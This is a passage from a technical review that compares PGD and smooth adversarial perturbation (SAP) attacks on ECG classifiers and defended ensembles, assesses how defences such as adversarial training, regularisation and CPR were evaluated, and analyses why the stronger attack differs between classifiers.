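|---|---|
| Noise-to-signal regularisation | 88.2% |
| Defensive distillation | 88.8% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 89.8% |
| Adversarial training | 90.1% |
| Adversarial distillation training | 91.4% |

The standard deviations are two to four points, so this test does not distinguish between the defences. Noise-to-signal regularisation comes last, although it was far better than Jacobian regularisation under direct PGD and SAP.

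These high scores are probably due largely to how the boundary attack works. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, for as long as steps and budget remain. The boundary attack instead moves back toward the original signal until the label is only just wrong, so a slightly different network can easily classify the result correctly. Here too, a second undefended network might have done nearly as well as the defended ones.

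The team did not attack the defended classifier directly because the attacked network misclassifies every finished example by construction, so its accuracy on them is always zero. A direct attack can still be a useful test if it is measured by the size of the final perturbation instead of accuracy. If the attack needed a change of 40 units on a defended classifier and 10 on an undefended one, that would be evidence of a real improvement. As with the Carlini-Wagner attack, a tester could also count only the perturbations that stay within the budget.

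The boundary attack was run on an undefended copy, and the resulting examples were then tested on the defended classifiers. These results therefore cannot be used to tell whether the defended classifiers have misleading gradients. The attack does not use gradients, but that would have mattered only if it had been run on them directly.

### Six attacks on the wrong network

Running more attacks doesn't establish white-box robustness if they are all computed on the same undefended model, even if some of them use that model's gradients. A software toolbox can produce FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and several black-box attacks with a few lines of code. If a tester computes six of these on an undefended model and passes the saved signals to the defended one, all six are transfer attacks. The results support only the claim that the defence recognises or tolerates perturbations made for the undefended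 model.

The risk is greater when the defence is trained on altered signals made on the same undefended model, because a network can learn the typical look of one model's perturbations. A generative network trained to label altered ECGs correctly could score close to 100% on similar signals and still fail when an attacker computes the perturbation through the generative network. A paper on such a defence has to state which model supplied the gradients and, for black-box attacks, which model was queried. If it states neither, the reader should assume the attack was transferred from the undefended model.

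### Designing the attack against the defence

A direct attack can still fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends an adaptive attack, which the tester builds after the defence is complete. The tester knows how the defence works and is bound only by the agreed limits, such as the budget. If the designers later change the defence, the old attack is no longer adaptive and they need a new one.

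Ordinary PGD on the finished network is a reasonable start for testing Jacobian regularisation or adversarial training, because these methods change only the weights. The attack may need adapting when a defence adds other components. Suppose an ECG classifier first rounds every sample to the nearest multiple of 10. A tiny change to a sample usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and neither PGD nor SAP can make progress. An attacker who knows about the rounding can include it when computing the label but omit it when computing the gradient. The steps then point in roughly the right direction, and the attack works again. If the defence adds random noise instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

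Shao and colleagues mention an ECG classifier that would need this kind of test. Its units output only signs, so it has no useful gradients, and they call it immune to traditional white-box attacks. But a black-box attack fooled it, though with visible perturbations. Without useful gradients, PGD can't search for harmful perturbations, so its failure doesn't show how many exist within a given budget.

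In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, none of them built for ECGs. Nearly all the original papers had already included adaptive attacks. The new attacks used only techniques already in the literature, but they still lowered the accuracy of all thirteen defences well below the claimed level.

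One of the thirteen combined an image classifier with a separate detector for each class. The system rejected an image if the detector for the predicted class did not recognise it. The original attack first made the classifier err, then raised the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes. Only the detector for the predicted class matters, so the attack was partly optimising scores that had no influence on the outcome. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at a time, raised its score until the classifier predicted it, and then raised the score of that class's detector. With the detectors set to reject 5% of legitimate images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. Both attacks had the same access to the system, and the improvement came from a better objective. An attack on an ECG system that asks for a new recording whenever a signal looks suspicious would likewise have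 to change the label and pass the check.

Tramèr and colleagues also point out that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. This applies to PGD and SAP too. They recommend that papers base their main evaluation on adaptive attacks and move the standard ones to an appendix. In their view, no automatic tool can replace designing adaptive attacks by hand. AutoAttack, a well-known collection of attacks, was run on four of the same defences, and in two cases it only partly succeeded where a hand-designed attack broke the defence completely.

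Hand-designed attacks differ from one defence to the next and depend on the tester's effort, so two ECG papers that each use their own adaptive attack are hard to compare. Shao's table is useful because every classifier was tested against the same SAP and PGD attacks. Direct PGD and SAP with fixed settings are a sensible common baseline for such comparisons, but showing that a particular defence works also requires an attack designed to break it.

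No one has yet tested adversarial distillation training with an adaptive attack. Its direct scores come from the same family of attacks it trained on, with ten steps in training and 20 or 60 in testing. Several of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had used adversarial training with too weak an attack, and the resulting models failed against stronger ones. An adaptive tester would at least add random starts, target each wrong label in turn and replace cross-entropy with the difference between logits. The 81.2% score under direct PGD might hold even then, since the final classifier is an ordinary network with no added components that could interfere with the attack.

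## What the two attacks do to the same classifiers

Unlike Shao and colleagues, Wiedeman and Wang gave PGD and SAP the same number of steps (20), as did Ma (100). Each study compared the two attacks at equal budgets on the same classifiers, and in both studies some classifiers lost more accuracy under PGD while others lost more under SAP.

### Eight ensembles under both attacks

Because networks trained on the same recordings share weaknesses, Wiedeman and Wang tried to make the three members of each ensemble learn different things.

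One method, feature decorrelation, works on the 64 numbers (features) to which each network reduces a recording just before its last layer. While the second network trains, the method fits a linear regression between its features and those of the first, and adds a penalty if the regression predicts well:

$$L_R = \log(SS_{total}) - \log(SS_{res})$$

SS_total is the total variation in the predicted features, and SS_res is the part that the regression fails to explain. If the regression explains nothing, the two are equal and the penalty is zero. If it explains 90% of the variation, the penalty is log 10, or about 2.3. The third network is penalized against both earlier ones. Training each network takes roughly six hours, and decorrelation adds about ten minutes.

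Fourier partitioning is simpler. The first network receives the whole signal, and the other two receive filtered copies that contain different frequencies and add up to the original.

Each network in the adversarially trained ensembles had two extra hours of training on PGD examples. The training budgets were 10 on PhysioNet 2017 and 0.025 on CPSC2018, the smallest budgets in the tests. DVERGE, a method from image research, trains each network on signals made so that their features in one of the other networks resemble those of a different recording. A conventional baseline and three combinations bring the total to eight training schemes. The tables show accuracy in per cent for all eight.

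| PhysioNet 2017 | Clean | PGD, ε = 10 | SAP, ε = 10 | PGD, ε = 50 | SAP, ε = 50 | PGD, ε = 75 | SAP, ε = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.8 | 66.8 | 68.9 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Decorrelation | 84.4 | 68.2 | 68.5 | 15.1 | 12.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Partitioning | 86.8 | 59.0 | 63.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Decorrelation + partitioning | 85.6 | 59.0 | 67.1 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
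| DVERGE | 84.2 | 61.4 | 63.4 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial training | 83.4 | 78.5 | 79.5 | 53.3 | 59.2 | 25.8 | 36.0 |
| Decorrelation + adversarial | 80.1 | 76.8 | 77.4 | 58.6 | 62.4 | 41.7 | 47.7 |
| All three | 81.5 | 77.5 | 78.1 | 53.9 | 59.4 | 31.4 | 40.9 |

| CPSC2018 | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.025 | SAP, ε = 0.025 | PGD, ε = 0.05 | SAP, ε = 0.05 | PGD, ε = 0.175 | SAP, ε = 0.175 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
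| Baseline | 80.3 | 33.0 | 29.1 | 13.5 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Decorrelation | 79.7 | 28.8 | 24.9 | 13.3 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Partitioning | 79.8 | 23.0 | 23.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Decorrelation + partitioning | 80.3 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 8.8 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DVERGE | 77.9 | 38.3 | 35.4 | 17.7 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 58.4 | 40.4 | 40.4 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Decorrelation + adversarial | 58.1 | 45.9 | 45.1 | 34.0 | 33.2 | 8.1 | 3.8 |
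| All three | 63.8 | 46.3 | 46.2 | 30.8 | 30.2 | 8.5 | 2.7 |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of 853 recordings from PhysioNet and 639 from CPSC2018, so a single recording changes a percentage by about 0.12 points on PhysioNet and 0.16 points on CPSC2018.

On PhysioNet, PGD is stronger than SAP against all three adversarially trained ensembles at every budget. The gap is under one point at ε = 10, 4 to 6 points at ε = 50, and 6 to 10 at ε = 75. At ε = 50, SAP is stronger against the decorrelated ensemble, which scores 12.1% under SAP and 15.1% under PGD. The remaining ensembles get almost nothing right at that budget, so the two attacks can't differ much. At ε = 10, where these ensembles still classify most recordings correctly, PGD is stronger against all of them.

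On CPSC2018, SAP is at least as strong as PGD in every comparison but one, where the difference is three recordings. At ε = 0.05, the baseline's accuracy is 13.5% under PGD and 7.5% under SAP. Even the ensemble with decorrelation and adversarial training loses more accuracy under SAP, and at ε = 0.175 it classifies less than half as many recordings correctly under SAP as under PGD. So adversarial training doesn't by itself determine which attack is stronger.

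The plain adversarially trained ensemble on CPSC2018 has the same results under both attacks. All 16 pairs of values match to two decimal places, across four budgets and including the paper's three measures of uncertainty. Two different attacks would not produce that by chance. Most likely the same results went into the table twice, so the row can't be used to compare the attacks.

The attack made little difference to the choice of defence here. The same ensemble comes first under both PGD and SAP at seven of the eight budgets, and at the eighth (0.175 on CPSC2018) the leaders are only a few recordings apart.

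Wiedeman and Wang also compare their baseline ensemble with Han's network, which SAP fooled 74% of the time at ε = 10. They give the ensemble's error rate as 33.18%, but that is under PGD. Under SAP it is 31.07%, and about half of those errors happen without any attack. If SAP corrected no errors, it made the ensemble misclassify about 18% of the recordings it had classified correctly, and this is the figure to compare with Han's 74%. Their conclusion that several networks are harder to fool than one may be true, but Han's attack computed 60 gradients on a single network, while theirs divided 20 among three.

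### When the attack used only one of the three networks

In an earlier preprint of the study, Wiedeman and Wang computed each attack on one network and tested the whole three-network ensemble on it, so the other two networks faced only a transferred attack. In the journal version, the attacks alternate among all three networks, although one sentence still describes targeting the first. Six ensembles have exactly the same clean accuracy in both versions, on both datasets, so they are almost certainly the same networks under different attacks.

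| PhysioNet 2017, ε = 50 | PGD on one network | PGD on all three | SAP on one network | SAP on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.9% | 2.8% | 16.2% | 3.3% |
| Decorrelation | 26.6% | 15.1% | 27.8% | 12.1% |
| Partitioning | 32.1% | 2.6% | 38.5% | 2.9% |
| Decorrelation + partitioning | 54.5% | 5.6% | 57.8% | 3.9% |
| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 53.3% | 66.7% | 59.2% |
| Decorrelation + adversarial | 60.1% | 58.6% | 64.8% | 62.4% |

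Attacking all three networks lowered the score of the combination of decorrelation and partitioning by about 50 points, but lowered adversarial training's score by only 5 under PGD and 8 under SAP. In the preprint, the combination scored highest under PGD at ε = 75, with 44.5% compared with 32.6% for adversarial training. In the journal version, the scores are 1.1% and 25.8%. Using two attacks didn't expose the problem in the preprint, because both ran through the same single network and gave similar scores.

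The change also affected which attack looked stronger. On the decorrelated ensemble at ε = 50, PGD was ahead by one point in the preprint, but SAP is ahead by three in the journal version.

The preprint's abstract claims superior robustness and uncertainty estimation for decorrelation with partitioning. The journal abstract claims only the uncertainty estimation. An ensemble can measure its own uncertainty by how much its networks disagree:

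$$I = H\Big(\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} f_k(x)\Big) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} H(f_k(x))$$

H is the entropy, which is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when all labels are equally likely. If the three networks give the same probabilities, I is zero. If each gives nearly all the probability to a different label, I is high, and the system could send the recording to a doctor.

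The paper measures this with "uncertainty accuracy", the share of recordings on which the ensemble is either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, averaged over possible thresholds. At ε = 50, the combination scores 67.7% under PGD and 66.4% under SAP, while the baseline scores 17.5% and 18.6%, so the type of attack again matters little. But the combination labels only about 5% of these recordings correctly, so nearly all the benefit depends on a doctor reviewing the recordings it flags. Neither attack was adaptive, because neither tried to avoid being flagged by pushing all three networks toward the same wrong label.

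### Regularised and adversarially trained networks

*Improve robustness of DNN for ECG signal classification* (2020), an early preprint on noise-to-signal regularisation, reported better robustness on MIT-BIH against PGD and SPSA, which estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs. Ma's later study added the SAP attack, the CPSC2018 dataset and two competing defences.

The ratio that noise-to-signal regularisation penalises is

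$$R = \frac{\epsilon\,\|w_y\|_1}{|z_y|}$$

where z_y is the right class's logit and ‖w_y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its gradients over all samples. Training adds β·log(R + 1) to the loss, where β sets the strength. Jacobian regularisation instead takes the square root of the sum of all the squared gradients, for every logit, and multiplies it by a strength λ. A network could lower the Jacobian penalty by shrinking all its logits by the same factor, which changes no labels. This would leave R the same, because the top and bottom of the fraction shrink together.

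For adversarial training, Ma gave clean and attacked signals equal weight in the loss and tried several training budgets. Ma chose the strength of each defence based on results under PGD. On CPSC2018, the validation set used for this had only 45 recordings. Raising β from 1.0 to 1.1 lowered clean accuracy on that set from 93.3% to 66.7%, so the choice of strength may partly reflect chance.

The MIT-BIH tests used a convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. The table gives accuracy at a budget of 0.1.

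| MIT-BIH, ε = 0.1 | MLP, PGD | MLP, SAP | Convolutional, PGD | Convolutional, SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Noise-to-signal | 73.4% | 81.2% | 72.4% | 85.4% |
| Jacobian | 38.5% | 50.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| Adversarial training at 0.1 | 57.1% | 24.5% | 64.7% | 73.8% |
| Adversarial training at 0.2 | 51.0% | 11.7% | 45.8% | 31.9% |
| Adversarial training at 0.3 | 32.8% | 5.0% | 13.5% | 2.2% |

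SAP is weaker than PGD against the undefended and regularised networks but far stronger against the adversarially trained MLPs, so Ma's conclusion that SAP is the weaker attack does not hold for all the networks. At a budget of 0.03, for example, the undefended MLP keeps 18.7% accuracy under PGD and 41.1% under SAP. The MLP adversarially trained at 0.2 keeps 51.0% under PGD and 11.7% under SAP. If both attacks stayed within the same limits, PGD missed a working perturbation for at least 39% of the beats.

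Ma's summary score, which combines clean accuracy with average accuracy over the budgets, shows the same reversal. The best adversarially trained MLP scores 80.7% under PGD and 68.5% under SAP, while the MLP with Jacobian regularisation scores 76.6% under PGD and 79.2% under SAP. Which of the two defences ranks higher therefore depends on which attack the tester uses.

On the convolutional network trained at 0.3, the stronger attack depends on the budget. At 0.05 this network keeps 14.5% accuracy under PGD and 31.2% under SAP, but at 0.1 it keeps 13.5% under PGD and 2.2% under SAP. A score averaged over budgets, like the one Chen and colleagues use, would hide this reversal. The convolutional results need some caution because four of the six convolutional networks have slightly different clean accuracies in the PGD and SAP tests, so the two tests may have used networks from separate training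 runs. The clean accuracies of the MLPs and the CPSC2018 networks match exactly.

On CPSC2018, changing the attack nearly reverses the order of the defences:

| CPSC2018 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | SAP, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.05 | SAP, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.4% | 55.3% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Noise-to-signal | 67.3% | 82.2% | 14.9% | 80.0% |
| Jacobian | 67.3% | 81.3% | 19.6% | 78.7% |
| Adversarial training at 0.01 | 63.6% | 70.2% | 6.9% | 46.4% |
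| Adversarial training at 0.05 | 57.3% | 34.2% | 39.6% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial training at 0.1 | 50.7% | 32.9% | 42.9% | 16.2% |

At a budget of 0.05, the network trained at 0.1 ranks first under PGD and noise-to-signal regularisation ranks fourth. Under SAP, noise-to-signal regularisation ranks first, 64 points ahead of the network trained at 0.1. Neither choice has much support if the attacker can pick the attack, because the top four defences all score between 14.9% and 19.6% when each is judged by its lower score. These figures could be lower still if a recording counted as correct only when it was classified correctly under both attacks, but Ma doesn't report joint results.

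Ma also added random noise to the recordings, and the results make some of the PGD scores look doubtful. Random noise of up to 0.05 lowers the accuracy of the network trained at 0.1 from 62.9% to 48.9%. A hundred steps of PGD with the same limit lower it to 42.9%, only six points further, while SAP lowers it to 16.2%. An attack that uses the network's gradients should normally beat random noise by much more than six points.

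Ma's SAP scores may also be too high. The study ran the original SAP code with 100 steps and left the other settings at their defaults. Han's experiments used a step size of 1 for signals in stored units. If that was the default and Ma's study applied it to signals between −1 and 1, each step would have moved every sample of θ with a nonzero gradient to the limit of the perturbation budget. SAP's failures on the regularised networks would then be weaker evidence of robustness. The cases in which SAP beat PGD would still stand, because a perturbation that fools a classifier shows that it is vulnerable, however crude the search that found it.

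### A defence tested only with SAP

*CPR*, a preprint from December 2025, treats SAP as the main threat. Its defence uses two encoders to split each ECG into two codes, the first meant to capture the P wave, QRS complex and T wave, and the second the background. The training loss favours rebuilding the signal from the first code inside a mask that marks the waves. The method also swaps backgrounds between recordings and requires the first code to stay the same, and it penalises changes in this code under a one-step attack.

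The tests used PTB-XL and a residual network with 18 layers. The scores are F1, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Defence | Clean | SAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Median smoothing of the input | 0.796 | 0.541 |
| CardioDefense (a denoiser) | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| *CPR* | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training with SAP | 0.795 | 0.712 |

Adversarial training gives the best score under SAP and barely lowers performance on clean recordings. The preprint calls it an "oracle" because it trains on the same attack used in the test, and favours *CPR* because it needs less computation.

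We can't tell from these results whether the gains extend to sharper perturbations without PGD scores for the same networks. The main text also doesn't give SAP's budget for these scores, although a separate graph runs from 0 to 0.1. Ma's adversarially trained MLPs did well under the attack they trained on and badly under the other, so the network that scored 0.712 in particular needs to be tested with PGD too.

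*CPR* claims to match the certified robustness of randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a recording and takes a vote. The two methods have equal F1 scores under one attack, but randomised smoothing can also prove that no perturbation below a certain size changes a label, and *CPR* has no such proof. The theoretical argument in *CPR* covers only a linear encoder and perturbations that are zero wherever the mask marks a wave, whereas SAP can change the waves.

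Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that the mask does little alone. A network with only the mask scores 0.533 under SAP, about the same as an undefended network. Splitting the signal into two codes raises the score to 0.608, and the full method reaches 0.613 in that experiment. Removing the consistency requirement lowers the score to 0.273, well below that of the undefended network. On recordings from a different database, without further training, *CPR* scores 0.437 under SAP, compared with 0.392 for the undefended network.

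*SCAR*, by the same two researchers, compares training on jagged and smooth perturbations. Their standard network scores 4.1% under PGD. After PGD training, the network withstands 90.2% of attacks with *SCAR*'s smooth universal perturbation, but training with the smooth perturbation leaves only 2.98% robustness against PGD. PGD training does not always protect against smooth attacks, since it left Ma's MLPs very weak against SAP. The 90.2% may be high because *SCAR*'s perturbation is universal, which usually makes it much easier to withstand than one computed for each recording.

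### Transformers and foundation models

As of October 2026, no study appears to have published both PGD and SAP results for the same ECG transformer or foundation model. A transformer directly relates distant parts of a signal, while a convolutional layer processes short stretches. A foundation model is a large network trained first on many recordings and then adapted to particular tasks.

The closest studies each lack part of the comparison. *SCAR* tests a partly transformer-based network, but only against universal perturbations made on another network. Yang and colleagues use a transformer-based autoencoder and Han's smoothing kernels, but their classifier is a convolutional network, and they measure how well it detects weak hearts with only a tenth of the training data. *Physiology-guided beat-level arrhythmia classification from ECG using a CNN-transformer hybrid neural network* evaluates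 its hybrid under recording noise, on small devices and in training that keeps data at separate sites.

The review *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning in Cardiology* finds a wider gap, with few cardiovascular studies testing their models in adversarial settings or offering guarantees. Results for convolutional networks are a poor guide to how a transformer would perform, because even an MLP and a convolutional network with the same adversarial training can differ in which attack hurts them more.

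### Which classifiers lose more to which attack

The table combines results from Ma (single networks) and from Wiedeman and Wang (ensembles). The gap is the largest percentage-point difference between PGD and SAP accuracy among the budgets where the named attack was stronger.

| Classifier | Data | Stronger attack | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended single networks | MIT-BIH | PGD | 30 |
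| Undefended single network | CPSC2018 | PGD | 59 |
| Regularised single networks | MIT-BIH | PGD | 56 |
| Regularised single networks | CPSC2018 | PGD | 75 |
| Adversarially trained MLPs | MIT-BIH | SAP | 39 |
| Convolutional network trained at 0.1 | MIT-BIH | PGD | 16 |
| Convolutional network trained at 0.01 | CPSC2018 | PGD, except at the two smallest budgets | 40 |
| Convolutional networks trained at 0.05 and 0.1 | CPSC2018 | SAP | 27 |
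| Adversarially trained ensembles | PhysioNet 2017 | PGD | 10 |
| Decorrelated ensemble | PhysioNet 2017 | SAP, from ε = 50 | 3 |
| Undefended and decorrelated ensembles | CPSC2018 | SAP | 6 |

Shao's results for single networks match the first four rows, since PGD was stronger on the undefended and regularised networks despite having fewer steps. Results are least predictable for adversarially trained networks. Among Ma's convolutional networks, the ones SAP hurts more than PGD does are those trained at larger budgets, at least at the higher test budgets. SAP also hurts all the MLPs trained on PGD examples more than PGD does, whatever their training budget.

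The clearest disagreement is over undefended classifiers on CPSC2018, where PGD is much stronger than SAP in Ma's study but slightly weaker in Wiedeman and Wang's. At a budget of 0.05, the SAP scores are close, at 8.0% for Ma's network and 7.5% for Wiedeman and Wang's ensemble, while the PGD scores are 0.0% and 13.5%. The studies differ in their networks, leads, kernels and test recordings, so the close SAP scores may be a coincidence. Still, Ma's PGD took 100 steps on one network, and Wiedeman and Wang's took 20 across three. SAP may have been stronger in their study only because PGD stopped too early.

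## Why the stronger attack differs from one classifier to another

A linear classifier is a good place to see how much strength smoothing costs an attack, because both PGD and SAP can find their best perturbation on it in a single step. It multiplies each sample by a fixed weight and adds up the products, and its label is right as long as this score is positive. As with FGSM, the best PGD can do is to move every sample t by ε against the sign of its weight w_t, which lowers the score by

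$$\epsilon \sum_t |w_t|$$

For SAP, what counts is the weights after smoothing with its kernel h, so it can lower the score by at most

$$\epsilon \sum_t |(h * w)_t|$$

Dividing SAP's sum by PGD's gives the share of strength that remains after smoothing:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t |(h * w)_t|}{\sum_t |w_t|}$$

The table gives the result for three long, repeating patterns of weights, ignoring the ends. In the pattern + + − −, for example, the first plus has a minus on its left and a plus on its right, so the kernel (¼, ½, ¼) turns it into −¼ + ½ + ¼ = ½.

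| Weights | After smoothing with (¼, ½, ¼) | ρ | ρ with Han's kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| + + − − | ½, ½, −½, −½ | ½ | 0.05 |
| + − + − | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

Han's kernels are much wider, so the weights must keep the same sign over more samples before SAP comes close to PGD. ρ is 0.50 when the sign changes every 10 samples and 0.83 when it changes every 30.

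This reason alone can reverse which of two classifiers is more robust. Suppose classifier A has 100 weights of +1, and classifier B has 100 weights that alternate between +2 and −2. With a budget of 0.1 and the short kernel, PGD lowers A's score by 10 and B's by 20, while SAP lowers A's by 10 and leaves B's unchanged. PGD therefore flips only B's prediction on a recording where both scores are 15, and SAP flips only A's on a recording where both are 8.

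### From one set of weights to a deep network

For small enough changes, the networks that Ma tested are also linear, with the gradients at the recording as their weights. A tester can compute ρ for any recording from one gradient, that of the correct class's logit minus a wrong class's logit. The gradients differ from one recording to the next. They also change as the attack changes the signal, so ρ at the original recording is only a rough guide over the whole budget, and an attack that follows the gradients may miss the best perturbation.

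On a linear classifier, SAP needs 1/ρ times PGD's budget to do the same damage. As a crude check of this on real networks, the table pairs budgets from Ma's results at which the two attacks reduced accuracy to about the same level.

| Network | Under PGD | Under SAP | SAP's budget divided by PGD's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended MLP, MIT-BIH | 18.7% at 0.03 | 20.4% at 0.05 | 1.7 |
| Undefended convolutional, MIT-BIH | 17.7% at 0.03 | 18.0% at 0.05 | 1.7 |
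| Undefended convolutional, CPSC2018 | 8.9% at 0.005 | 8.0% at 0.05 | 10 |
| Noise-to-signal regularisation, CPSC2018 | 79.6% at 0.003 | 80.0% at 0.05 | 17 |
| Trained on PGD at 0.01, CPSC2018 | 79.3% at 0.003 | 78.2% at 0.003 | 1 |
| MLP trained on PGD at 0.1, MIT-BIH | 75.4% at 0.03 | 75.9% at 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Trained on PGD at 0.1, CPSC2018 | 32.0% at 0.1 | 32.9% at 0.01 | 0.1 |

Other pairs of budgets give somewhat different figures, and the large figures may be too high because Ma's SAP possibly took steps that were too coarse. Whatever explains the spread in the upper rows cannot fully explain the last two. Since ρ is never above 1, the linear account allows no figure below 1, yet on the last network SAP needed only a tenth of PGD's budget to do as much damage.

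### Which frequencies the classifier relies on

ρ depends on how quickly a classifier's gradients change sign, so the gap between the attacks should depend on whether the classifier uses fast or slow features of the trace.

The main evidence that classifiers differ in this way comes from images. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues added wave patterns of equal strength, one at a time, to 1,000 small photographs and recorded the error rate at each frequency. An ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The same test on an ECG classifier would only require adding sine waves to recordings, but none of the studies that compare PGD and SAP on ECGs ran it.

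ECG classifiers may not behave like image classifiers. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, found that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset and are not inherently high or low. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds that they also depend on the model. In that study, two standard image datasets were sensitive to both high-frequency and low-frequency perturbations, and a third mainly to low-frequency ones. Since sensitivity varies this much even among image datasets, it needs to be measured separately for ECGs.

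The closest thing to a test on ECGs is Wiedeman and Wang's Fourier partitioning, which gives two of the three networks in an ensemble only some of the frequencies. A network that receives mostly high frequencies has to use them, so partitioning should increase an ensemble's vulnerability to PGD relative to SAP. The table shows the accuracy lost to SAP as a percentage of the accuracy lost to PGD, at the smallest budget for each dataset.

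| Ensemble | Without partitioning | With partitioning |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, PhysioNet 2017 | 88% | 84% |
| Decorrelated, PhysioNet 2017 | 99% | 70% |
| Baseline, CPSC2018 | 108% | 99% |
| Decorrelated, CPSC2018 | 108% | 100% |

The percentage falls in all four cases, as expected if the frequency explanation is correct. This supports the explanation only weakly, because each ensemble was trained once, some of the differences are small, and partitioning changes more than the frequencies a network uses.

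*CPR* offers another hint. It used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an input that most influence a network's output, and reports that an undefended network often focused on high-frequency artefacts outside the QRS complex. But Grad-CAM does not show which frequencies the network uses in those parts of the trace.

### What training on PGD removes

A linear classifier trained on PGD examples has to keep its score above zero even after PGD has subtracted ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This subtraction depends only on the size of each weight, not on whether the weight responds to a fast pattern or a slow one. How much a weight adds to the score depends on the ECG. If ε is 10 microvolts, a weight that picks up a 100-microvolt P wave adds up to 100 per unit of weight, and PGD subtracts 10. A weight that picks up a 5-microvolt ripple adds at most 5, and PGD still subtracts 10, so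 training drops it. Most of an ECG's amplitude is in waves that last tens of milliseconds, so PGD training should remove fast weights first and push ρ toward 1.

Image networks show a similar shift. In the wave-pattern test by Yin and colleagues, adversarial training made a network much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest. With random noise limited to the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one. PGD's perturbations were spread across all frequencies on the ordinary network but were mostly low-frequency on the adversarially trained one. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how training data affects robustness, reports the same trade-off from other image studies.

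Ma's networks partly fit this explanation. On CPSC2018, SAP needed ten times PGD's budget against the undefended network but about the same budget against the network trained at 0.01, at least for small perturbations. Training would cause this change if it removed the fast features.

Two other ECG results fit this explanation less well. On PhysioNet 2017 at a budget of 10, adversarial training should have raised SAP's damage relative to PGD's, but it fell from 88% on the baseline ensemble to 81%. This may be chance, because the two attacks differ by only eight recordings after adversarial training. The second result involves random noise, which contains all frequencies equally. Adversarial training made Yin's image network more robust to it. On CPSC2018, noise of up to 0.05 lowered the score of Ma's undefended network by 4.5 points. Training on PGD at 0.01 reduced that loss to about 2.5 points,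 consistent with the image result, but training at 0.05 or 0.1 increased it to about 14. The networks trained at 0.05 and 0.1 are also the CPSC2018 networks on which SAP beat PGD by a wide margin, so something other than the loss of fast features probably happened to them.

The account helps explain why the regularised networks resist both attacks. Noise-to-signal regularisation penalises the same sum that appears in PGD's formula. SAP's smoothed sum can't be larger, so keeping PGD's sum low limits both attacks as long as the network stays close to linear. The Jacobian penalty is the same for gradients that vary quickly along the signal as for gradients of the same amplitude that vary slowly. Adversarial training sets no such limit, and only trains the network to withstand the perturbations that the training attack finds.

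Even where PGD training removes fast features, it can make SAP at most as strong as PGD. If ρ rises from 0.1 to 1, PGD's advantage disappears, but PGD can still use every perturbation available to SAP.

### Kernel duration and sampling rate

The same kernels last longer at a lower sampling rate, which should weaken SAP. Suppose a classifier's weights change sign about every 33 milliseconds, whatever the recorder. With Han's kernels, ρ would be:

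| Sampling rate | Samples between sign changes | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 125 Hz (MIT-BIH) | 4 | 0.16 |
| 300 Hz (PhysioNet 2017) | 10 | 0.50 |
| 500 Hz (CPSC2018) | 17 | 0.71 |

SAP should then need about six times PGD's budget on MIT-BIH and 1.4 times on CPSC2018. Ma left the kernels at their default settings on both datasets and found the opposite pattern, with factors of 1.7 on MIT-BIH and 10 on CPSC2018 for the undefended networks. The kernels must still have an effect, since it follows from the arithmetic, but some other factor outweighs it.

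The most likely explanation is again frequency. The MIT-BIH beats are sampled at 125 Hz, so they can't contain anything above 62.5 Hz, while the CPSC2018 recordings are sampled at 500 Hz and can contain frequencies up to 250 Hz. The CPSC2018 network may have learned to use the higher frequencies that the MIT-BIH beats lack. This is a guess, and the two networks also differ in size, leads and diagnoses.

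Wiedeman and Wang's results don't support kernel duration as the main explanation either. Their CPSC2018 kernels smooth more at 50 Hz than their PhysioNet 2017 kernels, yet SAP did better relative to PGD on CPSC2018. Neither study ran two sets of kernels on the same classifier, so the effect of duration on measured accuracy is untested.

### When PGD misses what SAP finds

The remaining explanation is how each attack searches for a perturbation. Both attacks have the same limits, so when only SAP changes a recording's classification, PGD must have failed to find a perturbation that works.

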